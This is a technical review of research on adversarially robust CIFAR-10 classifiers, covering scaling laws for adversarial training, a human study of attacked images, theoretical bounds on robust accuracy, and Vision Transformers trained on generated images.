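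The three approaches agree much less about the distant future. At 10²⁵ operations, with images of the quality already available, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. On the straight line from loss to accuracy, these losses correspond to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. Approach 1 predicts higher accuracy mainly because it has no floor on the loss.

### Testing the law on new networks

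Bartoldson and colleagues then trained new networks at sizes the scaling law recommended. In all but one run, they added one original CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images.

The most direct test of the scaling law is a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, the optimal size under the law for Wang and colleagues' budget. Its clean accuracy was 93.11%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, which is 0.9 points, or 90 test images, above that of the WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights. This gap is larger than the usual spread between training runs, and it is more than twice the sampling error unless the two networks disagreed on over 2,000 images.

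Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, on 500 million samples. They had only 300 million distinct generated images, so they used many of them twice. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training took an estimated total of about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, seven times as many as for Wang and colleagues' network, and raised robust accuracy by three points. RobustBench has tested this network and the WRN-82-8, and its results match the reported figures.

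Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and no photographs. They report that it reached 71.7%, so the original photographs are not essential in the final stage of training, although the image generators had learned from them.

The published constants allow a rough comparison between the law's predictions and these results, if FID is taken as 1.65 in every case. Because the constants have only two or three digits, rounding could shift all the predictions by a point or so.

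| Network | Weights | Samples | Predicted, PGD-40 | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 70.8% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% | 73.71% |

AutoAttack scores are normally about a point below PGD-40 scores, so all three networks did roughly a point better than predicted. The original photographs in their training data could explain this, since the law describes training on generated images alone. The law predicts the differences between the networks well. It predicts that the WRN-94-16 will lead the WRN-70-16 by 2.9 points, and the measured lead is 3.0.

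### The plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate

With unlimited computation and perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which the straight line converts to 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90% based on their own small study, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. The 10³⁰ operations would keep 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 busy for about 3,000 years.

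The table shows the PGD-40 accuracy calculated from the constants of Approach 2, with the budget split optimally between network size and data.

| Operations | Best generator used (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The claim that further progress would take an impractical amount of computation doesn't depend on the plateau being at 90%. Under this law, each tenfold increase in computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. With the best images available to Bartoldson and colleagues, reaching 80% would take about 10²⁵ operations, some 7,000 times as many as their best network. A plateau at 95% or even 100% would make little practical difference to getting from 74% to 80% by adding computation. Better images would help much more. At 10²¹ operations,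 perfect images would add four to five points, about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation.

The claim that robust accuracy can't exceed about 90% is much stronger, because it covers networks of any size trained for any length of time. It depends on the fitted floor and on how that floor changes as the images become perfect. Approach 3 puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to 87%. If that were right, no amount of computation would reach human performance, and the 10³⁰ figure would be meaningless. Even under Approach 2, the curve is almost flat at 10³⁰, so a one-point change in the target can change the required computation by a factor of a thousand or more.

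### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The scaling law was fitted to runs that took between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three powers of ten. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extends the curve by almost ten more powers of ten. The WRN-94-16 run tested the law beyond the fitted range, but it took only six times as much computation as the largest fitted run. That increase is too small to show whether the curve levels off at 90%, at 95% or not at all.

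The conversion from loss to accuracy adds another extrapolation. The line fits the observed networks well (R² = 0.98), but the best of them had a robust accuracy of only about 71%. Extending the line to a loss of 0.48 gives 90%, and extending it below 0.34 gives accuracies above 100%, so the true relationship must flatten at some point. If it flattens before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower than 90%. The TRADES loss also includes the loss on clean images and penalises changes in the network's probabilities that don't change its answer. Part of the loss floor could therefore remain even if a network labelled every attacked image correctly.

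No one has trained on images with an FID of zero, and the lowest value in the study was 1.65. At that FID, the law's plateau is 84%, so six of the 90 points come from extrapolating to perfect images. It is also unclear whether an FID of zero describes perfect data, because FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. A generator that reproduced the 50,000 training photographs would have an FID of zero but add nothing. Gowal and colleagues had already found a generator with a lower FID than the DDPM whose images were less useful for training.

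Finally, the law describes wide residual networks trained in one particular way. Its floor covers everything that extra weights and images don't fix. This may include attacked images that have become unrecognisable, but also weaknesses of the architecture, the ten-step training attack and the choice of β = 5, so a better method could lower the floor. In laws for language models, by contrast, researchers often read the floor as the randomness of text itself, which no model could predict. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures, and they suggest testing whether the law holds for other datasets and for Vision Transformers, which other researchers have since trained at a similar scale.

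Training methods have changed little since then. In 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* still described Wang and colleagues' method as the state of the art and built on it. So the law may describe the next few networks quite well, even if it is a poor guide to what is possible in principle.

### An earlier study with weaker returns

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already examined how far extra computation could raise robust accuracy. The two studies are not fully independent, because Bhavya Kailkhura of the Livermore laboratory worked on both. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from one to ten) and the length of training,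 and trained with or without a million DDPM-generated images.

They sorted the runs by cost into 19 groups, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted a simple power law:

accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The study contrasts this with ordinary training, where accuracy improves much faster with added computation. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation.

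The Livermore law predicts a larger gain, about two and a half points, for a tenfold increase starting at 10²¹ operations. The most likely reason for the difference is data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so they mostly used extra computation for larger networks, more attack steps or repeated passes over the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues could use it to train on new images. Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that data mattered, since networks trained with the generated images gained more from scale than those trained without them.

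The runs span only a factor of 100 in computation, and the power law explains about three quarters of the variation in the best accuracies (R² = 0.76). Its exponent is rounded to 0.01, so the fitted value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015. At 60% accuracy, that range corresponds to a gain of 0.7 to 2.1 points for ten times the computation. A power law in accuracy also has no upper limit, so it can't be used to estimate a ceiling.

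More worryingly, Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce DeepMind's published result. They rebuilt the training method from the papers and released code, and trained a WRN-70-16 on a million generated images. It scored 59.92% under AutoAttack, compared with the published 63.58%. They checked the code, architecture and settings carefully but could not find the cause of the gap. Their best network reached only 60.14%.

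This means that unnoticed details of an implementation can lower a score by 3.7 points, more than Bartoldson and colleagues gained over Wang and colleagues with seven times the computation. A scaling law fitted to one team's code may therefore be inaccurate for another's. The gap doesn't cast doubt on the leaderboard, because RobustBench tested the DeepMind team's own weights.

### Scaling studies since 2024

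Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, studied scaling with a different kind of defence. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which makes it easy to prove how large a change an image can withstand. They limited the overall (ℓ2) size of the change to 36/255, so their figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

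They trained these networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation the same by training for more epochs on the smaller sets. Each doubling of the data raised provable accuracy by about five points. More computation without more data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. The networks could fit the full training set almost perfectly even at a perturbation budget of 1, seven times the usual one, so their size did not limit their accuracy. This agrees with the Livermore advice to train smaller networks on more data.

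Prach and Lampert also give an example in which robust learning needs far more data than in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each "image" has many features that are either 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination. One more feature is tiny, but its sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier needs only this feature to be always right. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the class of every combination of the large features. With 20 large features there are more than a million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number. A perfect robust classifier exists, so the obstacle is again a lack of data.

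CIFAR-10 photographs show a similar but less extreme effect. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still labelled about 85% of test images correctly. A robust network can't rely on such faint patterns because an attacker can easily overwrite them. On this account, adversarial training progresses slowly because of a shortage of data, and its slow progress would not by itself imply a ceiling below 100%.

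*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 ImageNet models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about three percentage points on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13 points. But few of these models had any adversarial training, and the attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the image, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study supports the idea that robustness improves slowly with scale, but it does not test the Livermore law.

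Research on language models is more mixed on whether scale favours the defender. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders using adversarial training did, although larger models might eventually reverse this. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the computation needed to keep the success rate of attacks on a spam classifier below 10% rose more slowly than the computation used for the model's original training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, in models that handle both images and text, extra computation when answering helps most if the model is already robust. The Livermore law covers only computation used for training.

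Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason for the remaining gap. For each class, they adjusted images of random noise until a network assigned them to that class with at least 90% confidence, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary WRN-28-10, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is never far from it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum.

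Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust remained far from the dimension for photographs. The comparison probably overstates the difference from human vision, because people also recognise a cat in a photograph with a little noise added. Noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images a person would accept is much larger than the set of clean photographs. The correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, but it gives some reason to think that the best networks of 2024 still classify images quite differently from people, and that the remaining errors are not all due to the attacked images.

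## Whether people can still recognise the attacked images

In their 2024 study, Bartoldson and colleagues tested RobustBench's assumption that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows. They asked people to label the attacked images that their best network had misclassified. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy on the benchmark is about 90%, close to the plateau that their scaling law predicts.

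### The human study

AutoAttack defeats the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images and then the clean version. They worked through batches of 100 images in a web application, at their own convenience over several days. For every image they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high, where "low" meant the class was very hard to make out. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

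On average, people labelled 63.7% of the attacked images correctly, or about 1,675 images. This was about 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the clean versions, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. Confident answers were usually right, but unconfident answers were often right too, so a correct label doesn't always mean the person recognised the object.

GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 of the attacked images (44.12%). In a preliminary trial, its accuracy rose by about 5% when the prompt warned that some images might have been attacked, but Bartoldson and colleagues left the warning out because the human participants had not received the same details. GPT-4's score doesn't measure its robustness, because the attacks targeted a different network.

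To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. Adding the 1,675 images that people did label correctly gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The attack accounts for roughly 6.5 of the missing 9.5 points. If people scored 63.7% on the attacked images and 25 points more on the clean ones, they still mislabelled about 11% of the clean ones, or some 300 pictures. On the same assumption about the other 7,371, human accuracy without any attack would be about 97%. The remaining three points come from photographs that are hard to identify at 32 × 32 pixels or have doubtful labels. The sample contains many difficult pictures because the network, whose clean accuracy is 93.68%, mislabelled 632 of the 2,629 before any attack.

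### Invalid images and the corrected score

An attacked image is invalid if it no longer recognisably shows the class it is labelled with. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images, or some 280, were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In one, a horse had taken on the features of a dog, and in another, a cat had taken on those of a bird. The other invalid images were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

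The rule probably misses some invalid images, because participants can guess. Suppose an attacked image of a cat looks just as much like a dog, and all four participants guess between the two. At least two of them will guess "cat" about 69% of the time, and the image will then count as valid.

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network labels 7,371 correctly under attack. This raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the human score also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is 17.0 points behind people on the valid images, compared with 16.8 on the full set. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human performance than the usual score suggests, which is true only if the usual score is compared with 100%. Invalid images explain most of the human errors on the full set, but hardly any of the difference between people and the network.

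The correction also slightly favours the network, because the participants looked only at images it had misclassified. Some of the 7,371 images it labelled correctly might also be unrecognisable after an attack. If 3% of them were, removing those too would lower the corrected score to about 79.0%.

Attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on this image teaches the network to call a dog-like animal a horse, which could make it worse at recognising dogs. They suggest removing invalid images from training as well, but their evidence is preliminary and they did not measure how common the problem is.

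### Whether 90 percent is a limit

The human score estimates how well three people did on images made to fool a neural network. Some features of the study strengthen the case for treating this score as a limit, while others weaken it.

The most important limitation is that the attacker was not trying to fool people, so any change that misled a person as well as the network did so by chance. An attacker who could optimise against human vision would presumably mislead people on more images, so true human robust accuracy is probably below 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not measure how people would perform under such an attack.

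The assumption about the other 7,371 images also makes the estimate too high. People would surely mislabel a few of them, and every 1% they mislabelled would lower the human score by about 0.7 points. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on average human performance.

All three participants were familiar with CIFAR-10 and knew that the images had been attacked, so members of the public would probably do worse. But a majority vote among many careful viewers would probably do better than the average individual. A change of five points in accuracy on the 2,629 images moves the overall score by only 1.3 points.

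AutoAttack would change the images differently for another network, and so make a partly different set unrecognisable. Allowed changes could therefore make at least as many test images unrecognisable as this one attack did, which again pushes the estimate down. The 9,273 remaining images are also not a fixed new benchmark, because correcting another network's score in the same way would require a separate human study.

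A network could do better than people. The best ordinary networks already label nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the 97% implied for people. The benchmark also counts the original label as correct even if the attack has made the picture look like something else. A network that answered "horse" for the dog-like horse would be marked correct, although people would disagree. A network that matched the labels on every valid image and failed on all 727 invalid ones would score 92.73%, and it could score higher by giving the original label for some of the invalid ones.

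The close match between the human score and the scaling law's plateau is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears, because about three percentage points of the human error are ordinary mistakes that people make even on clean images. The score would also change with a different attack or different participants.

### Misleading people with robust networks

An experiment on larger pictures gives better evidence that small changes can alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked one ordinarily trained version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and three versions adversarially trained at different strengths. They showed the attacked photographs to 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine categories, such as dog, frog and insect.

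The attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With attacks on an adversarially trained network at the same budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When these attacks aimed at a particular category, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

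The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain this, because the effect was much the same for times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. People were still harder to fool than networks. The changes to the images had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy by the same amount as that of a second copy of the adversarially trained network.

A likely explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore many of the faint patterns that an ordinary network relies on, so the attacker has to alter shapes and textures that people also use. If so, invalid images would become more common as networks become more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to expect such images. A test that worked well for the networks of 2018 would also be less suitable for the best current ones.

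However, Gaziv and colleagues used a much larger budget than usual. They limited the ℓ2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value, to 30 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture, each value can change by about 20 out of 255. The standard ImageNet attacker can change each value by only 4, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 6. The experiment shows that robust networks can guide an attacker to changes that mislead people, but not that many ImageNet pictures become invalid at 4/255. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the direct evidence is still the Livermore team's small study.

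### Distances between the classes

Robust accuracy would also have a limit if images of different classes lay so close together that no classifier could separate them robustly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance (the largest difference in any single pixel value) from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 on the 0-to-255 scale. Between test images and differently labelled training images, the smallest was 0.220, or 56.

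An attacker with a budget of 8 can close a gap of at most 16 by moving two images towards each other. The nearest two images with different labels are 54 apart, so the boxes of allowed changes around such images never touch. Three other datasets gave similar results, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures in two of them. The toy example in which Zhang and colleagues found a total conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on classes that touch, but these measurements suggest that classes of photographs do not touch.

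Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. The classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the new picture. A horse is at distance 0 from the class of horses and at least 54 from every other class. After an attack with a budget of 8, it is at most 8 from the horses and at least 46 from every other class, so the classifier still chooses horse. With these distances, the proof works for any budget below 27.

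This classifier needs access to every possible picture of a horse, but a real learner has only 5,000 training photographs of each class, and the one nearest to a new photograph of a horse may well show a deer. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier differs from a nearest-neighbour search on any finite sample. They also acknowledge that their measurements describe the images in the datasets, while the theorem concerns all the images that could occur. Some of those images might be very close to others with different labels. They argue only that such pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

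Separation in ℓ∞ distance is also a fairly weak property. Two photographs can look alike and still be far apart, because a single pixel that is light in one and dark in the other makes the distance large. The proof does not use what the pictures show, and it would probably work almost as well if someone shuffled the labels among unrelated photographs.

The measurements are therefore compatible with the invalid images. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a horse by at most 8 and people now see a dog. No dog photograph in CIFAR-10 lies within 54 of the original horse, but that doesn't rule out the altered picture, which isn't in CIFAR-10. Distances between the sampled photographs don't show what the pictures between them look like. The classifier in the proof would still answer "horse", since the picture is closest to a horse, and the benchmark would count that as correct, so its 100%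 score would include answers that people disagree with.

Yang and colleagues see learning as the main obstacle. When they trained a network with plain adversarial training, its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With the TRADES loss (β = 6), dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points. With plain adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy. Prach and Lampert also see learning as the obstacle.

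### Bounds from overlapping classes

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, leads to the opposite conclusion. If a blurred picture of an animal's back comes from a cat 80% of the time and a dog 20% of the time, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all pictures.

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that requiring robustness raises the unavoidable error, because images near the border between two classes have to take the labels of neighbours on both sides. For CIFAR-10, they calculate an upper bound of 67.49% on robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The highest provable robust accuracy they cite at that budget is 62.84%.

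They first estimate how likely each possible picture is for each class, using kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth bump of probability around every sampled image and adds the bumps together. Next they average this estimate over the attacker's box, which spreads each class outwards by the size of the budget. They prove that this averaging never reduces the Bayes error. Finally, they count every picture within the attacker's reach of a border between classes as an error, and add the chance of a wrong label for the remaining pictures.

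The method gives sensible results on a simple dataset with a known distribution, made up of points in two overlapping crescents. No classifier can exceed 91.46% accuracy on this dataset, even without an attack. The calculated bound on robust accuracy was 85.72%, and a network trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%.

For photographs, this argument differs from that of Yang and colleagues because of the bumps. When two differently labelled images are 54 apart, Yang and colleagues treat them as points, so a border halfway between them is 27 from each and safely out of reach. Zhang and Sun surround each image with a bump of other pictures that might have occurred. If the bumps are wide enough to meet in the middle, some of those pictures lie close to the border and count as lost, but if they are narrow, none do. The sampled images don't show how wide the bumps should be, and estimating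 a smooth distribution over 3,072 values from 5,000 images per class is extremely unreliable.

The final formula is also stricter than the benchmark, because it scores the classifier on the spread-out distribution instead of the original one. Suppose one class covers the numbers from 0 to 100, the other covers those from 120 to 220, and the attacker can move each number by 8. A border at 110 is perfectly robust. But after spreading, the classes extend to 108 and 112, and the formula counts about 0.5% of cases as unavoidable errors.

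In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun say that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some overlap between classes is inevitable. They point to CIFAR-10H, for which many people relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures and more than a third of the images did not get a unanimous label. Some overlap is plausible, but one careless answer is enough to break unanimity. Their own estimates put the Bayes error without an attack at only about 3% to 5% on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. They also prove that it is zero for any dataset in which identical pictures always have the same label. The two arguments therefore agree about a finite test set that meets this condition, but differ about the unseen pictures around it.

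A weaker definition of robustness would allow higher robust accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that may fail on a small share of the changes within the budget. Their error still has a lower bound, but it is only the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller box of changes. This is little help on RobustBench, which allows no failures.

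The leaderboard gives another reason to doubt the 67.49% figure. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change available at 2/255, so a network's true robust accuracy can't be lower at the smaller budget. The best network scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is above a bound that should hold for every classifier at 2/255. The bound could still be correct, but only if AutoAttack missed harmful changes on more than 600 of the 10,000 test images, far more than the 13 or fewer that MultiTargeted added on other networks.

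## Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, wide residual networks, alone or combined with other components, held the first 21 places on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The best Vision Transformer ranked 44th, with a robust accuracy of 57.58%. But in 2025 a team at Jinan University in Guangzhou reported 74.97% for a Vision Transformer, more than a percentage point above the leaderboard's best network.

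### How a transformer reads a small image

The first layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. With patches of 2 × 2 pixels, a 32 × 32 image becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each containing 12 numbers (four pixels in three colours).

The network turns each patch into a longer vector, which has 768 numbers in the Base size, and adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. It also includes one extra vector that belongs to no patch and that it later uses to classify the image. The 257 vectors then go through a stack of blocks, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large.

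Each block begins with an attention layer. From every vector it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and then it mixes the values:

output(i) = Σ over j of a(i, j) · v(j), where a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

Here d is the length of the query, and a(i, j) is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. If there were three patches and the bracketed numbers for one of them were 2, 1 and 0, its weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer makes several such mixtures in parallel and adds the result to the original vectors. A small ordinary network then processes each vector separately.

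A convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole image, so the network can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. It also treats nearby pixels as related. A vision transformer has fewer such assumptions built in, so it has to learn more from examples about how images are organised. Researchers therefore expected it to need far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

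The patches have to be small because the 16 × 16 patches common on larger images would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four. But the network applies nearly all its weights to every patch, so halving the patch width roughly quadruples the computation.

### Transformers in 2022

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) investigated in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* whether transformers' poor robustness came from their design or their training. In ordinary training, researchers make up for the assumptions about images that transformers lack by heavily altering the training images. They blend pairs of images, paste parts of one into another, apply random distortions and erase random areas.

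Debenedetti and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four methods on a small transformer, using 100 classes from ImageNet. The networks trained with none of the four, or with random erasing alone, were the most robust. They were 3.84 points more robust than the network trained with all four and lost no clean accuracy. A likely reason is that the attacks already make the training images hard enough. The final recipe leaves out the heavy alterations, increases the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

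Debenedetti and colleagues trained three transformers, of a type called XCiT, on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. From smallest to largest, they score 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58% on RobustBench. The best wide residual network at the time scored 66.56%. RobustBench's notes mention no generated images for the transformers, whereas a wide residual network trained on generated images had already reached 66.10%.

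### The Jinan training method

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that transformers had failed on CIFAR-10 because they overfitted, and that generated images would solve this. They trained two standard transformers, ViT-B/2 (85 million weights) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), on CIFAR-10 and the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated with EDM in 2023.

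They also kept most of the 2023 training method, including the TRADES loss with a ten-step attack, weight averaging and a mix of 80% generated and 20% original images. They lowered β, the loss's weight on robustness, from 5 to 3 and used much stronger label smoothing. They tested the final weights instead of stopping early, so they needed no validation images and could train on all 50,000 original images.

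The other change was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Wide residual networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Wu and colleagues used Lion, which combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign. Apart from weight decay, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

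Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and ViT-L/2 scored 74.97% after 10,000. ViT-L/2's clean accuracy was 95.76%. Elsewhere, the paper gives its robust accuracy as 74.94%, a difference of three images.

### Which settings mattered

Generated images made by far the largest difference. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of generated images, and the table shows some of the results.

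| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The paper labels the robust column "AA", for AutoAttack, but the figures come from 40 steps of PGD, which took less computation. The difference in attack is why ViT-B/2 appears to score 73.52% here and only 71.31% after twice as much training. AutoAttack would probably lower these scores by at least two points, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard scores.

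The results support the idea that transformers need a lot of data. Without generated images, ViT-B/2 was eight points less accurate on clean images than the WRN-70-16 DeepMind trained on CIFAR-10 alone in 2020. Generated images raised ViT-B/2's robust accuracy by almost 17 points, while the best WRN-70-16 results rose by about 14 points between 2020 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the training of wide residual networks also improved in other ways.

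It is less clear whether overfitting was the problem. In robust overfitting, clean accuracy usually holds up while robust accuracy falls. The transformer trained only on photographs had poor clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at the last epoch was well above the 45.29% that Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had at the end of training without generated images. The transformer faced a weaker attack, but even a generous allowance for that would not close the gap. It may have failed to learn enough about the images, though only its accuracy on attacked training images could settle the question.

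The transformer did best at a share of 90% and wide residual networks at 80%, which Wu and colleagues take as further evidence of the need for data. But the transformer's scores at 80%, 90% and 100% differ by at most 0.25 points, too little to identify a best share from what appear to be single runs.

The weight β had a surprisingly small effect on robustness. After 2,000 epochs, AutoAttack accuracy was 71.22% at β = 2, 71.31% at β = 3, 70.98% at β = 5 and 70.69% at β = 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% at β = 2 to 93.07% at β = 6, so putting more weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy without making the model more robust. The robust accuracies at β = 3 and β = 5 differ by only 33 images, although Wu and colleagues call the result at β = 3 markedly better. Its advantage of almost one point in clean accuracy is more convincing.

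With label smoothing at a strength of 0.4, the target probability is usually 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. Earlier work had found that smoothing this strong hurts wide residual networks, but it did not hurt the transformer, whose robust accuracy was 70.52% without smoothing and between 70.88% and 71.07% at every strength from 0.1 to 0.4.

Wu and colleagues set aside no validation images and compared settings on the test set, so their choice of settings may have inflated the final scores. The differences between settings are so small that the effect could hardly exceed a few tenths of a point.

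To check that Lion wasn't responsible for the improvement, they also used it to train a WRN-28-10, halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay to keep training stable. The network reached 67.42%, only 0.11 points more than Wang and colleagues had achieved with SGD. ViT-B/2 did badly with SGD, reaching a clean accuracy of just 75.06%, but it used the learning rate meant for wide residual networks, so better tuning might have helped.

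### Whether transformers beat wide residual networks

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3.9 points, from 71.07% to 74.97%. The lower figure is from Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16, which was trained for 2,000 epochs, while ViT-L/2 was trained for 10,000. Most of Wu and colleagues' experiments were complete when the Livermore network took first place with 73.71%, and they left it out of their main comparison but discuss it later in the paper. ViT-L/2 leads that network by 1.26 points.

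The Livermore network is the fairer comparison because it trained for about as long. Wu and colleagues don't define an epoch, but they describe the Livermore run, which used 500 million samples, as 10,000 epochs. An epoch must therefore mean 50,000 images, as it did for Wang and colleagues. On that reading, both networks trained on 500 million samples.

ViT-L/2 has fewer weights, 302 million compared with 366 million, but it uses each of them more often. Wu and colleagues report 21.85 billion operations for one pass through the smaller ViT-B/2 and 38.81 billion for a WRN-70-16, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. The ViT-B/2 figure is almost exactly its 85 million weights times the 257 vectors it processes. The same calculation gives about 78 billion operations for ViT-L/2.

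The next table compares total computation, using the Livermore team's estimate of 27 passes per training sample and their practice of counting additions and multiplications separately. The transformer totals are estimates.

| Network | Weights | Samples | Operations | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 94.35% | 71.31% |
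| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 100 million | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| WRN-82-8 (Livermore) | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
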